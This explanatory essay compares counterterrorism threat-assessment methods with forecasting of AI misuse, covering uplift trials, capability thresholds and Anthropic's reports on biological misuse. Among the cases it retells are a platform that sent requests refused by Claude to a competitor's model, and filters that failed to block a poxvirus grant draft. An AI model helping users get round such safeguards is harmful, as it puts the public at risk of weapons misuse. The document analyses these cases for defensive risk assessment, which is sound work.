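# Counterterrorism threat assessment methods and the forecasting of AI misuse

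## What threat assessors and AI uplift researchers each try to estimate

Counterterrorism threat assessors judge who might carry out an attack, how they would do it, and how likely and harmful it would be. Intelligence agencies, police forces and academics have done this work for decades, mostly on bombings, shootings and hijackings. AI companies and governments now face a related problem, because AI models may help people carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks. In both cases the worst events are rare, and attackers hide what they are doing and change their plans when they see a new defence. But the two fields developed separately and mostly measure different things.

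Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5 (the UK's domestic security service), used the AI researchers' term "uplift" in his annual speech on threats to the country on 13 October 2026. According to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), he worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if governments did not put effective guardrails around AI. His greatest concern about the misuse of AI, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), was that terrorists would develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. He said that this had not happened yet.

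McCallum also announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it sits inside MI5 and draws on experts from the National Crime Agency, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. Its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities". MI5 already had similar centres for terrorism and state threats.

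Likelihood is harder to estimate for biological threats than for most of what MI5 deals with. McCallum could cite terrorists MI5 had caught trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, but he had no such case for AI-assisted biological weapons, and a warning that something might happen doesn't establish how likely it is.

### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

Terrorism researchers usually treat risk as a function of three quantities. In the most common numerical version, threat is the probability that someone attempts a particular attack in a given period, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm that a successful attack would do. Multiplying them gives the risk:

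risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a railway station faces a 2 percent chance of an attempted attack each year, that one attempt in four would succeed, and that a successful attack would kill 40 people. The risk is 0.02 × 0.25 × 40, or 0.2 expected deaths a year. This figure is an average loss, not a probability, and its main use is to help officials compare the station with other sites, such as an airport. Much of the formula's appeal is that it is easy to explain. Analysts can estimate the harm from past attacks, but they often have only their best guess for the chance of an attempt.

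A threat assessment need not contain any such number. The UK's national terrorism threat levels, for example, are defined in words. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026), from the police's counterterrorism advice site, lists them as LOW ("an attack is highly unlikely"), MODERATE, SUBSTANTIAL, SEVERE ("an attack is highly likely") and CRITICAL, which adds "in the near future". The level in May 2026 was SEVERE. No level has a percentage, and only CRITICAL mentions timing, though vaguely. That is probably enough for a venue manager who wants to know how alert the staff should be. But if one minister reads "highly likely" as 70 percent and another reads it as 95 percent, later events won't show which of them was right.

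A forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date, such as a 2 percent chance that a biological attack kills more than 100 people in the UK before the end of 2030. A good threat assessment can identify the group, the method and the likely target without giving a forecast. Someone can also defend a figure of 2 percent with no idea which group would be responsible.

Statisticians use "risk" in a further sense, and it matters for policy. They attach risk to an action and not to a place or a group. To calculate it, they list the possible states of the world, give each a probability, and work out the loss if they take the action and that state turns out to be the true one:

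risk of an action = the sum, over all states, of (probability of the state × loss from the action in that state)

Suppose a city estimates a 2 percent chance of a plot against its station. Without extra patrols, a plot would cause 500 units of harm, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 500 = 10. Patrols cost the equivalent of 4 units whether or not there is a plot, and they cut the harm from a plot to 150. The expected loss with patrols is 4 + (0.02 × 150) = 7, so the city should pay for them. If the chance of a plot is 1 percent, the expected losses are 5 without patrols and 5.5 with them, so it should not. Most people would call both chances "unlikely", but the right decision differs between them.

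Similarly, an AI developer deciding whether to restrict a model has to weigh the misuse a restriction might prevent against the legitimate work it would hinder. The same biological abilities that could aid an attacker also help people who work on drugs and vaccines.

### Uplift, uplift trials and capability thresholds

Uplift is how much AI increases a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with what they could do without it. That comparison is hard to make. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. Indian investigators reportedly alleged that the main accused had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive device. This is evidence that a terrorist used AI, but much weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody knows how far the accused would have got with the videos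 alone.

Uplift trials are meant to solve this by comparing people who have AI access with a control group that does not. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to the two groups, give everyone the same task (usually a safe stand-in for part of the dangerous one), and measure how well each group does. With enough volunteers, random assignment makes the groups similar in other ways, so the researchers can attribute the difference to AI.

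Researchers need a threat model to choose the volunteers and the task. A threat model specifies the attacker, resources, method, target and harm. A trial designed around a novice working alone with a small budget may reveal very little about an attacker such as a state laboratory with trained staff.

AI developers use results like these to decide on safeguards. Several of the largest have published policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised to add safeguards. A typical biological threshold is the point at which a model could give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a known weapon. Before releasing a new model, the developer tests it with sets of questions, probing by experts, and sometimes uplift trials. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards such as filters that block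 dangerous answers, closer monitoring of accounts, and tighter security against theft of the model.

A developer may also act when it is unsure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold.

A threshold of this kind depends on what the model can do, not on how many people want to use it for an attack. This is partly practical, since a company can test its own model but can't survey potential attackers. So a model can cross a threshold when almost nobody would misuse it, or stay below one while a few skilled people get a lot of help from it. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is therefore only one input to a forecast of attacks.

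### The quantities in a misuse forecast

A full forecast of harm from AI misuse requires estimates of at least six quantities. Counterterrorism researchers and uplift researchers have each focused on some of them.

| Quantity | Meaning | Who has mostly studied it |
|---|---|---|
| Willing actors (N) | People or groups who want to carry out this kind of attack | Counterterrorism analysts |
| Attempts (A) | Average number of serious attempts per willing actor in the period | Counterterrorism analysts |
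| Success without AI (S) | Chance that an attempt would work if nobody intervened and the attacker had no AI | Counterterrorism analysts, from past cases; uplift researchers, from control groups |
| Change due to AI (U) | How much AI adds to that chance | Uplift researchers |
| Defence (D) | Chance that police, suppliers or others stop an attempt that would have worked | Counterterrorism analysts; AI developers, for their own safeguards |
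| Harm (H) | Deaths or damage from an attack that gets through | Public health and biosecurity researchers; counterterrorism analysts, for conventional attacks |

A simple model multiplies them:

expected harm = N × A × (S + U) × (1 − D) × H

A hypothetical example shows why the whole chain matters. If 20 willing actors each make an average of half an attempt per decade, there will be ten attempts. Without AI, 1 percent of attempts would work, and defenders stop half of those, leaving 0.05 successful attacks per decade. If AI raises the chance of success from 1 to 2 percent, the figure doubles to 0.1. With only two willing actors, it doubles from 0.005 to 0.01. An uplift trial would find the same doubling in both cases, although the expected number of successful attacks is ten times higher in the first.

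The model is too simple because it lets AI change only U, when AI could change every other term as well. If biological attacks start to look easier, more people may try them. In the first example, twice as many attempts would raise the expected number of successful attacks to 0.2, four times the figure without AI, but a trial that measured only success would show just a doubling. AI may also help defenders, and CSIS expects it to strengthen counterterrorism agencies. A forecaster therefore needs to compare the total in a world with the AI system to the total in a world without it.

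Counterterrorism has the most to offer on the first two quantities, and its evidence suggests small numbers for biology. CSIS argues that terrorist groups tend to be conservative about weapons because a failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose the whole group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Most groups have shown little interest in biological attacks that would kill very large numbers of people. This is a reason to expect a low N, but such weapons were out of reach for nearly all of these groups, and some may become more interested if that changes.

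AI companies now have their own evidence of attempted misuse, but it is hard to count attempts from it. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) says that in September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of people who hid their location and tried to get Claude to help make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. The disclosure covered activity from December 2025 to August 2026, and EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* notes that Anthropic did not claim that the users intended harm. Some may have been ordinary scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic also can't count people it failed to notice or people who used another company's model, so the actual number of attempts could be lower or higher than five.

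Most of the evidence about U comes from tests of models and from trials. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that leading models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions, according to EconoTimes. They still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells) from start to finish. The institute warned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real-world work. U can be small even when a model answers questions well, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment, a way to deliver the weapon, and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to write down.

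Sources also disagree about whose chances AI improves. McCallum mentioned unsophisticated actors. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, whom Constantin quotes from a Guardian article, thinks states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". If Lentzos is right, U is largest for people whose S was already high, and a trial with novices would find little uplift even if the danger were growing. CSIS expects lower-level attackers to become modestly more competent, but it is writing mainly about ordinary terrorist violence, so its view doesn't settle the question for biology.

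Defence (D) can change without any change in AI. Voluntary UK guidance from October 2024 recommends that companies selling made-to-order DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. D might rise if the government made the guidance mandatory, which EconoTimes describes as still an option.

### Three questions for every method

Anyone who wants to use a counterterrorism method on AI misuse can ask three things about it.

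1. Does it measure the right quantity?
2. Can anyone check its output?
3. Does it still work when the technology changes within months?

The UK threat level is a poor answer to the first question for biological weapons because it covers all forms of terrorism together, so a stabbing would confirm it as much as a pathogen release would. Scoring groups by capability and intent comes closer because the scores at least apply to particular actors. An uplift trial measures U directly, but only for volunteers, who differ from terrorists in motive and often in skill.

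Forecasts of rare events are hard to check. If the true chance of an attack is 1 percent a year, there is a 90 percent chance of ten years without one, and if it is 0.1 percent, there is a 99 percent chance. Ten years without an attack therefore barely helps to show which estimate is right, even though one risk is ten times the other. Uplift trials are easier to check because a second team can repeat them. Threat assessments often can't even be read by outsiders, since the evidence is secret. McCallum said that the new centre would give the government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views. That would save ministers some confusion, but when nobody can test an assessment against events, a competing assessment is one of the few ways to find a mistake in it.

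Counterterrorism analysts have had the least reason to ask the third question. Terrorists' weapons have changed slowly, so an analyst can learn a good deal about next year's attacks from those of the past twenty years. But AI developers release new models every few months, so a trial that takes half a year to plan, run and publish may have tested a model that its developer has already replaced. The AI Security Institute's finding about plasmid design was ten months old when McCallum gave his speech.

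## Capability and intent

Analysts who rate a group by what it can do and what it wants to do are using a formula from the Cold War. The political scientist J. David Singer published it in 1958, in a paper about disarmament. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, gives the original wording:

threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer multiplied capability by intent, so the threat is zero if either is zero. Övet (2020) illustrates this in *Terörizm Kaynaklı Tehditlerde İstihbarat Kurumlarının Tehdit Değerlendirmesi* with an example from the security scholar Richard Betts. Britain and France have enough nuclear weapons to destroy dozens of American cities, but the United States doesn't worry about this because neither country wants to attack it. Joshua Sinai, who studies terrorism, adds intent to capability instead. Under his formula, Britain would be a substantial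 threat to the United States because of its submarines alone, so Singer's seems better.

Later users of Singer's formula mostly dropped the words "perception" and "estimated". Those words mattered because the formula describes what the defender believes, and a government that misjudges its enemy will get the wrong answer even if it applies the formula carefully.

Singer was also thinking about states. Cold War analysts could count Soviet tanks, missiles and soldiers. By Övet's account, each superpower usually took the other's hostility for granted and judged the threat by capability alone, so each armed itself against the other's weapons and both felt less safe. Terrorist groups are harder to assess because they work in secret and can appear almost anywhere. Övet thinks the formula is too simple for them, though most proposed replacements keep capability and intent and add other terms. Richard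 Pilch's 2004 model for bioterrorism, for example, multiplies capability and intent by vulnerability. Pilch thought nobody could establish intent with certainty in such cases, so analysts would have to estimate it.

US policy has kept both terms too. National Security Memorandum 13 (NSM-13), the Biden administration's main counterterrorism document, defined terrorism risk as a function of terrorists' intent and capability, the target's exposure or vulnerability, and the host government's willingness and ability to deal with the threat. Senior officials were to review their priorities every quarter in light of changes in that risk. The White House has since issued a new strategy, the subject of the Atlantic Council's *The future of US counterterrorism*.

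None of these formulas has units. In a misuse forecast, intent should help determine how many people are willing to attack and how often they try, and capability should help determine how often they succeed. But an intent score of 3 doesn't mean three people or three attempts, and analysts can easily forget that when they multiply it by another number.

### The Defense Department's score

The US Joint Staff first published its Joint Risk Analysis Methodology in 2016 and issued the current version in December 2023. One part of the Defense Department applies it to terrorism like this:

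1. Experienced practitioners and other experts fill in a threat survey, which gives a number for the threat.
2. They fill in an operations survey, which gives a number for the pressure that operations put on that threat.
3. Analysts subtract the operations number from the threat number. The difference puts the threat in a probability category: 1 (the pressure exceeds the threat), 2 (the pressure can mitigate it), 3 (the threat exceeds the ability to mitigate it) or 4 (the threat overwhelms mitigation or is unchecked).
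4. They put the harm in a consequence category, also from 1 to 4.
5. They multiply the two categories. The result, from 1 to 16, corresponds to a low, moderate, significant or high level of risk, and they plot it on a chart.

The department has illustrated each consequence category with an example. The death tolls show how far apart the categories are.

| Consequence | Example | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
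| 1, minor | Bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, 2000 | 17 sailors |
| 2, modest | US withdrawal from Lebanon after the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks | 241 US service members, in the bombing |
| 3, major | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Nearly 3,000 |
| 4, extreme | An existential threat, such as a large attack with a weapon of mass destruction | No precedent |

The final score has no separate number for intent. Intent can affect the result only through the threat survey, and readers can't see that effect in the finished chart.

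The subtraction in step 3 is also a problem because it hides how much a low score depends on pressure. Suppose (on an invented scale) that one group scores 9 for threat and 7 for pressure, while another scores 3 and 1. Both differences are 2, so the groups go in the same probability category. If the United States halves the pressure on each, the difference rises to 5.5 for the first group but only to 2.5 for the second. A commander who takes a low score as permission to move forces elsewhere may therefore remove the pressure that kept the score low.

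The multiplication in step 5 causes a larger error. An attack with a mass-casualty weapon in probability category 1 scores 1 × 4 = 4, the same as an attack the size of the Cole bombing in probability category 4, which scores 4 × 1 = 4. Suppose the first would kill 100,000 people and has a 1 percent chance of happening in a year, and the second would kill 17 and has a 50 percent chance. The expected deaths are 1,000 a year for the first and 8.5 for the second. They would be equal only if the annual chance of the mass-casualty attack were about 1 in 12,000, and the definition of category 1 doesn't imply a chance that low.

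This happens because the categories are ranks, not amounts. In the table, deaths rise more than tenfold from category 1 to category 2 and again from 2 to 3, but the score only doubles at the first step and rises by half at the second. If every category on both scales stood for a roughly tenfold increase, analysts should add the two numbers, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. But the probability categories don't stand for tenfold increases, since they describe a balance between threat and pressure rather than a chance of attack.

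### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Many organisations use grids of this kind. Cox (2008) examined their mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, with terrorism among the uses he had in mind. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. Very different risks can end up in the same cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of Cox's examples, in which a US military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

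Cox found that when more likely hazards tend to do less harm, a risk matrix can be "worse than useless", leading its users to make worse decisions than they would by choosing at random. For example, suppose a matrix has two rows and two columns, with likelihood divided at 50 percent and severity at 50 deaths. A threat that is low on both is rated "low", and a threat that is high on only one is rated "medium".

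| Threat | Chance | Deaths | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40 | Low | 16 |
| B | 60% | 10 | Medium | 6 |
| C | 10% | 60 | Medium | 6 |

The grid ranks B and C above A, although A is by far the largest risk. Tossing a coin would be a better way to rank A against B, because it would be right half the time. Terrorism roughly fits the pattern, since small attacks are common and very large ones are rare.

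Matrices can be improved to some extent. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a version whose cells get bigger as the risk increases, a shape that the UK government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. Members of the public who used this version to judge which risks were worse answered 11 of 18 questions correctly. That is better than a misleading grid, but guessing would have produced about nine correct answers if each question offered two choices.

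Cox's complaint about the inputs would apply even to a perfectly drawn grid, because choosing a category takes judgement and two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk. For a terrorist group, intent is usually the hardest thing to judge.

### The missed threat from Yemen

In 2009 American analysts misjudged the intent of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP). The group had formed that January, when al-Qaeda's Yemeni and Saudi branches merged. The Combating Terrorism Center's *AQAP in Yemen and the Christmas Day Terrorist Attack* describes the merger as a step towards being able to act globally. The Yemeni branch had attacked the US embassy in Sana'a in 2008, and in 2009 AQAP tried to kill a Saudi prince. On Christmas Day a Nigerian, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to set off a hidden bomb on a flight from Amsterdam as it descended into Detroit.

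The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure. The last is that analysts at the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Counterterrorism Center had focused on AQAP's threat to American interests in Yemen rather than to the United States itself. In Singer's terms, they had estimated the group's intent to attack the United States as close to zero, and because he multiplies intent by capability, the estimated threat was small however great the group's capability.

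Experts still disagree about what evidence the analysts had. For *Show and Tell* (2024), Dodwell, Rassler and Cruickshank interviewed 30 practitioners, academics and private-sector specialists about signs that a group is planning attacks abroad. One said AQAP had looked like a regional threat and the signs of the group's intent were unclear, although there had been signs about the bomber himself, including his father's warnings. Another said AQAP had openly named the United States as a prime enemy, and that analysts had seen the statements but given them too little weight. The second account points to a more serious problem with the intent axis, because it means analysts can have the right evidence and still choose the wrong score.

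It also fits what the other interviewees thought. Of the 30, 21 named a group's own messages as a sign of primary concern, and several complained that governments often don't take these messages seriously. But al-Qaeda and its imitators now produce so much propaganda that analysts struggle to pick out the real threats. One interviewee added that analysts are usually least likely to see the signs that reveal most about a future attack.

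Scoring capability and intent separately can also lead analysts to count the same evidence twice. In the interviews, some experts listed as a sign of intent exactly what others listed as a sign of capability, and several said that developing a specialised capability is itself a major sign of intent. If analysts learn that a group is working on bombs for airliners, they might raise both its capability and its intent from 2 to 3. The product of the two scores would then rise from 4 to 9 because of one piece of evidence.

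A better intent score might not have stopped Abdulmutallab, because most of the other failures on the committee's list were more mundane. The State Department could have revoked his visa but didn't, and an FBI analyst couldn't open relevant reports because her computer profile was misconfigured. The White House (2010) also concluded that the government had pieces of intelligence about the plot but didn't follow them up properly. The committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight and that the important reports had been among thousands of others.

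Still, low ratings can make failures like these more likely. Two senators on the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, wrote that the National Counterterrorism Center's daily threat reports tracked only the most serious threats, and that no single office examined all the rest. Analysts who rate a group's intent as low spend less time looking for evidence about it, so they are less likely to find evidence that would raise the rating.

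### Criticisms of the score, and a defence

Michael Mazarr, a defence analyst, argued in 2015 that a leader who sees a rating such as "moderate risk" can't tell which assumptions and guesses went into it, or how many close judgements could have gone the other way. He thought a good process should force leaders to argue about the assumptions, and that a single coloured label gives them an excuse to avoid that argument.

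Kim Cragin of the National Defense University argues in *A Better Way to Talk About Risk* (2025) that the Joint Staff's method works badly for risks that change as quickly as terrorism, because a coup, a split in a group or an American raid can make a rating out of date before the next review. Cragin wants shorter time horizons, repeated planning and clear categories of risk. Cragin also proposes a formula that divides a combined measure of risk to the mission and risk to the force by the number of previous strikes plus one.

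That formula at least lets the score respond to events, but it assumes that strikes reduce the threat. The first strike halves the score and the second cuts it to a third of its original value. One expert whom Dodwell and colleagues interviewed believed the attacks in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 were a direct response to American and allied pressure on Islamic State in Syria. If so, Cragin's score would have been falling while the group's intent to attack Europe was rising.

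There is still a good case for scoring. The people who fill in the surveys work on terrorism every day and have seen intelligence that nobody else has. Separate essays from each of them would be very hard for a commander to compare. When they all answer the same questions, the commander can see that five experts agree about a group's operations but disagree about its aims, and can ask why. This requires reporting the individual answers, because an average can hide disagreement. If two experts choose 1 and two choose 3, the average is the same as if all four choose 2, but the split is worth investigating.

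Psychologists who assess individual extremists have got further, with at least nine published instruments, some of which researchers have tested on real offenders. Little is publicly known about how accurate the government's scores for whole groups have been. Without that record, the defence of these scores supports using them to organise a discussion but not as a forecast.

### Capability thresholds leave out intent

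AI developers' capability thresholds keep only one of Singer's two terms. A developer tests whether a model could help someone to do serious harm and largely takes it for granted that such a person exists. (It is also possible for a model to cause harm without any hostile user, which Singer's formula has no way to represent.)

Developers have good reasons to focus on capability rather than intent, besides the difficulty of surveying potential attackers. A terrorist group's skills are available only to that group, but a model offers much the same abilities to everyone with an account. If a model has 100 million users and one in ten million would use it for a biological attack, ten users would do so, and the developer has a reason for safeguards even without knowing who they are.

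Assuming hostility when forecasting AI misuse also avoids the worst effect it had in the Cold War, when one superpower built missiles because it expected the worst, and the other felt threatened and built more. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions doesn't threaten anybody in that way.

Developers are left without any estimate of how many people would try to misuse a model. They can do without one when a safeguard imposes little burden. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could carry out tasks on the web, as "High" capability in biology, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model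 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

These decisions make sense if a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary filter. But their value also depends on the number of willing attackers. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has passed a threshold. Without safeguards, a model past the threshold would add an expected 0.05 successful attacks a decade if there are 20 willing attackers, or 0.005 if there are two. If each attack would kill 100,000 people and the safeguards work perfectly, they save an expected 1,000 lives a decade in the first case (0.2 × 0.05 × 100,000) and 100 in the second. Either figure would probably justify a narrow filter that seldom inconveniences anyone. The case for keeping large numbers of biologists away from a useful model is much stronger with the first figure.

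Developers are now closer to that harder choice. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests clearly showed that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Their safeguards were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says the evidence is no longer certain for its current models. It has therefore released the most capable of them, notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological questions that could serve good or harmful ends. The reasoning is the same as in May 2025, but it now concerns a more skilled attacker, and the safeguards hinder ordinary scientists much more.

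### What misuse reports reveal about intent

AI companies can see what people ask for when they think nobody is watching, which intelligence agencies usually have to infer. Sometimes the requests make intent obvious without an intent score. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Within hours of what seems to have been a failed test launch, the group returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong.

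A user's purpose is much harder to judge in biology. The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic did not accuse them of intending harm. In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can contribute to better vaccines. Anthropic was worried partly because the application presented the researchers as civilians but included plans to do the work at a military institute. The platform these scientists used had also started sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

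The other cases were no clearer:

- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu. Filters on the stronger models confined the work to two weak ones, and Anthropic judged that their help was mainly clerical.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, and Claude's filters did not block it.
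- A researcher built a collection of venom toxins with the explicit goal of finding new painkillers and other medicines.
- A researcher who was redesigning toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

A user who is vague about a toxin's identity is suspicious, but may be a scientist hiding promising work from competitors. Anthropic argues that open malice often suggests a user is unsophisticated, because a more capable attacker would make each request look harmless. If so, the clearest evidence of intent comes disproportionately from the people least able to carry out an attack, and analysts who rely on it will underrate the most dangerous users.

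A person's intent may also differ from that of the organisation behind them. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. An analyst who judged each scientist's motives accurately would have missed the programme. In the AQAP case, one of the experts thought the signs about the bomber had been clearer than those about his group.

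Anthropic's cases can't be used to estimate how common such intent is. The company chose them because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical misuse. These users also drew attention partly because they hid their locations, which a would-be attacker in London or Chicago would have no need to do.

The closest thing to a count comes from a separate search, in which Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm. This is more useful than five chosen cases because it includes innocent activity. But it covers state institutions, not terrorists, so it can't supply the number of willing actors in a terrorism forecast.

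Anthropic also has an interest in how people see its work. The Florida radio station WDBO noted that the company published the report while planning to sell shares to the public. Anthropic might want to look vigilant or to avoid alarming investors, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious. Readers can add their own bias. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons", an intent that Anthropic had declined to assert.

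The report's cyber cases give analysts a reason to put more work into judging intent. Anthropic writes that the sophistication of a cyberattack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because lone individuals can now run operations that recently needed skilled teams. If AI gives many actors similar abilities, capability will be less useful for telling the dangerous ones from the rest. This hasn't happened in biology, where attackers still need materials and practical skill.

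Anthropic has in effect begun to assess intent again, one user at a time. It concluded from the toxin cases that a filter can't reliably identify an expert's intent, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. These would check who users are and where they work. The company says other developers have taken similar steps. The checks should stop many impostors, but they would be less effective against a state weapons programme that employs real scientists at real institutes. Most of Biopreparat's researchers could have truthfully said they had no intention of making a weapon.

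## Red-cell analysis

A red cell is a small group that thinks or acts as the enemy would, or argues against the accepted view. In 2009 most American analysts thought AQAP threatened Americans mainly in Yemen, and a red cell could have argued that the group was about to attack the United States itself. The CIA already had such a unit, but the Christmas Day bomber still surprised the agency.

The "red" in "red cell" comes from the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet army. In a talk about his book, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, the security analyst Micah Zenko said that the earliest public use of "red team" he had found was from 1963. It described a Pentagon game in which players started from an end result and worked backwards to its causes. People now use "red team" and "red cell" almost interchangeably for several activities that produce quite different evidence.

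| Activity | What the group does | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative analysis | Writes a paper that challenges the accepted view or explores an unlikely event | Analysts may have overlooked a possibility |
| Physical probe | Tries to get past a real defence, such as an airport checkpoint | Skilled people can get past that defence |
| Adversarial test of an AI model | Tries to get harmful help from the model | The model's safeguards can fail |
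| Design or building exercise | Attempts part of what an attacker would have to do | At least one group could do that part |

Probes and adversarial tests provide evidence about defence (D in the misuse forecast), and building exercises about the chance that an attempt would work (S). None of these measures how many people want to attack or how often they would try.

### The CIA Red Cell

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, set up the agency's Red Cell two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zenko writes in *Red Team* that Tenet wanted it to "tell me things that others don't" and to make senior officials uncomfortable. The cell began with six or seven people and deliberately included no experts on terrorism. The reason, according to Zenko, is that specialists know their subject in great detail but are the least likely to see another way to frame it or to expect a sudden break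 with the past.

A red cell without specialists may not notice that one of its ideas is impractical. This probably matters little in a paper about foreign opinion but a lot in one about biological weapons, where the practical obstacles largely determine how great the danger is.

One of the cell's formats is the "what if" paper, a method described in a 2009 CIA manual on analytic techniques. Analysts assume that an unlikely event has happened, work backwards to find a believable path to it, and list early signs that events are following that path. In a February 2010 memo, the Red Cell considered what would happen if foreigners saw the United States as an "exporter of terrorism", including how this might make other governments less willing to cooperate with Washington on terrorist suspects. The analysts took the change in opinion as given, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still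 think the change very unlikely.

A premortem applies similar reasoning to a plan. Participants imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. According to Zenko, drug companies do something like this when a medicine is about to lose its patent, hiring outsiders to think through everything that could go wrong.

The CIA labels Red Cell papers differently from its ordinary analysis so that readers don't mistake them for the agency's main judgement. Richard Haass, interviewing Zenko for the Council on Foreign Relations, suspected that the label also made the papers easier to dismiss. Zenko thought the cell still had a lot of influence but agreed that officials get used to the cell and come to expect its dissent. The agency has tried to time the papers to the president's schedule, since officials rarely read a provocative memo about a problem they aren't worried about that week.

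Imitating a particular enemy seems to have been less useful. Intelligence staff at US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, played the part of Islamic State. Zenko said that commanders hadn't found this very practical, and that the results weren't much different from what they could read in *The Economist*. He thinks questioning its own assumptions is harder for an organisation, and more valuable.

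### Do structured techniques improve accuracy?

In 2004 Congress required US intelligence agencies to have a process for alternative analysis. Congress had little evidence that this would make the agencies' judgements more accurate, and for a long time the agencies did little to test this. Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce of RAND, a US research institute, reported in 2016 that the agencies did not systematically evaluate their structured analytic techniques, which include "what if" papers, premortems and red cells. In a pilot review, they found that intelligence reports based on such techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes than other reports, but they did not establish that those reports were right more often.

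David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the accuracy of a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses in a 2018 experiment with 50 intelligence analysts. Analysts using the technique list rival explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. One group had just been trained in the technique and used it on a probability problem. The other group had no training and solved the problem however it liked. The untrained group was slightly more accurate.

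The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and averaged the results across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 percent. Competing hypotheses is a different technique from a red cell, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about red cells. But it shows that a method can look rigorous and have official approval without improving analysts' estimates.

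The evidence on premortems is also about confidence rather than accuracy. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins found in 2010 that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than an ordinary critique did. That helps if the plan is bad, but it makes people's judgment of a good plan worse.

Arguing against the accepted view can also make a forecast worse. In 1976 hardliners in the Ford administration thought the CIA was underestimating Soviet nuclear forces, and they got the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, to give a panel of outside experts access to the same intelligence. This panel, Team B, reached much more alarming conclusions than the CIA's analysts. Much of what it wrote about Soviet weapons later turned out to be exaggerated. Its members were free to disagree with the CIA, but the people who wanted the exercise already expected them to find a greater threat.

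Red teams have sometimes estimated probabilities, most famously before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan. Several groups independently judged how likely he was to be living there, and accounts of the discussions give figures from about 40 percent to 95 percent. The question suited probability estimates unusually well because it had a yes or no answer and the raid settled it. Bin Laden was there, which favours the higher figures, but one case can't show that the people who gave them were better forecasters.

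### Airport probes and tests of AI models

Testing a real defence produces countable results. According to Zenko, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then responsible for US airline security, formed a red team in 1995. Its six or seven security experts consistently got weapons and explosives past airport screeners. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, later told the 9/11 Commission that it had succeeded up to 90 percent of the time. The team reported its findings to the FAA, but Zenko says the agency's leaders ignored them.

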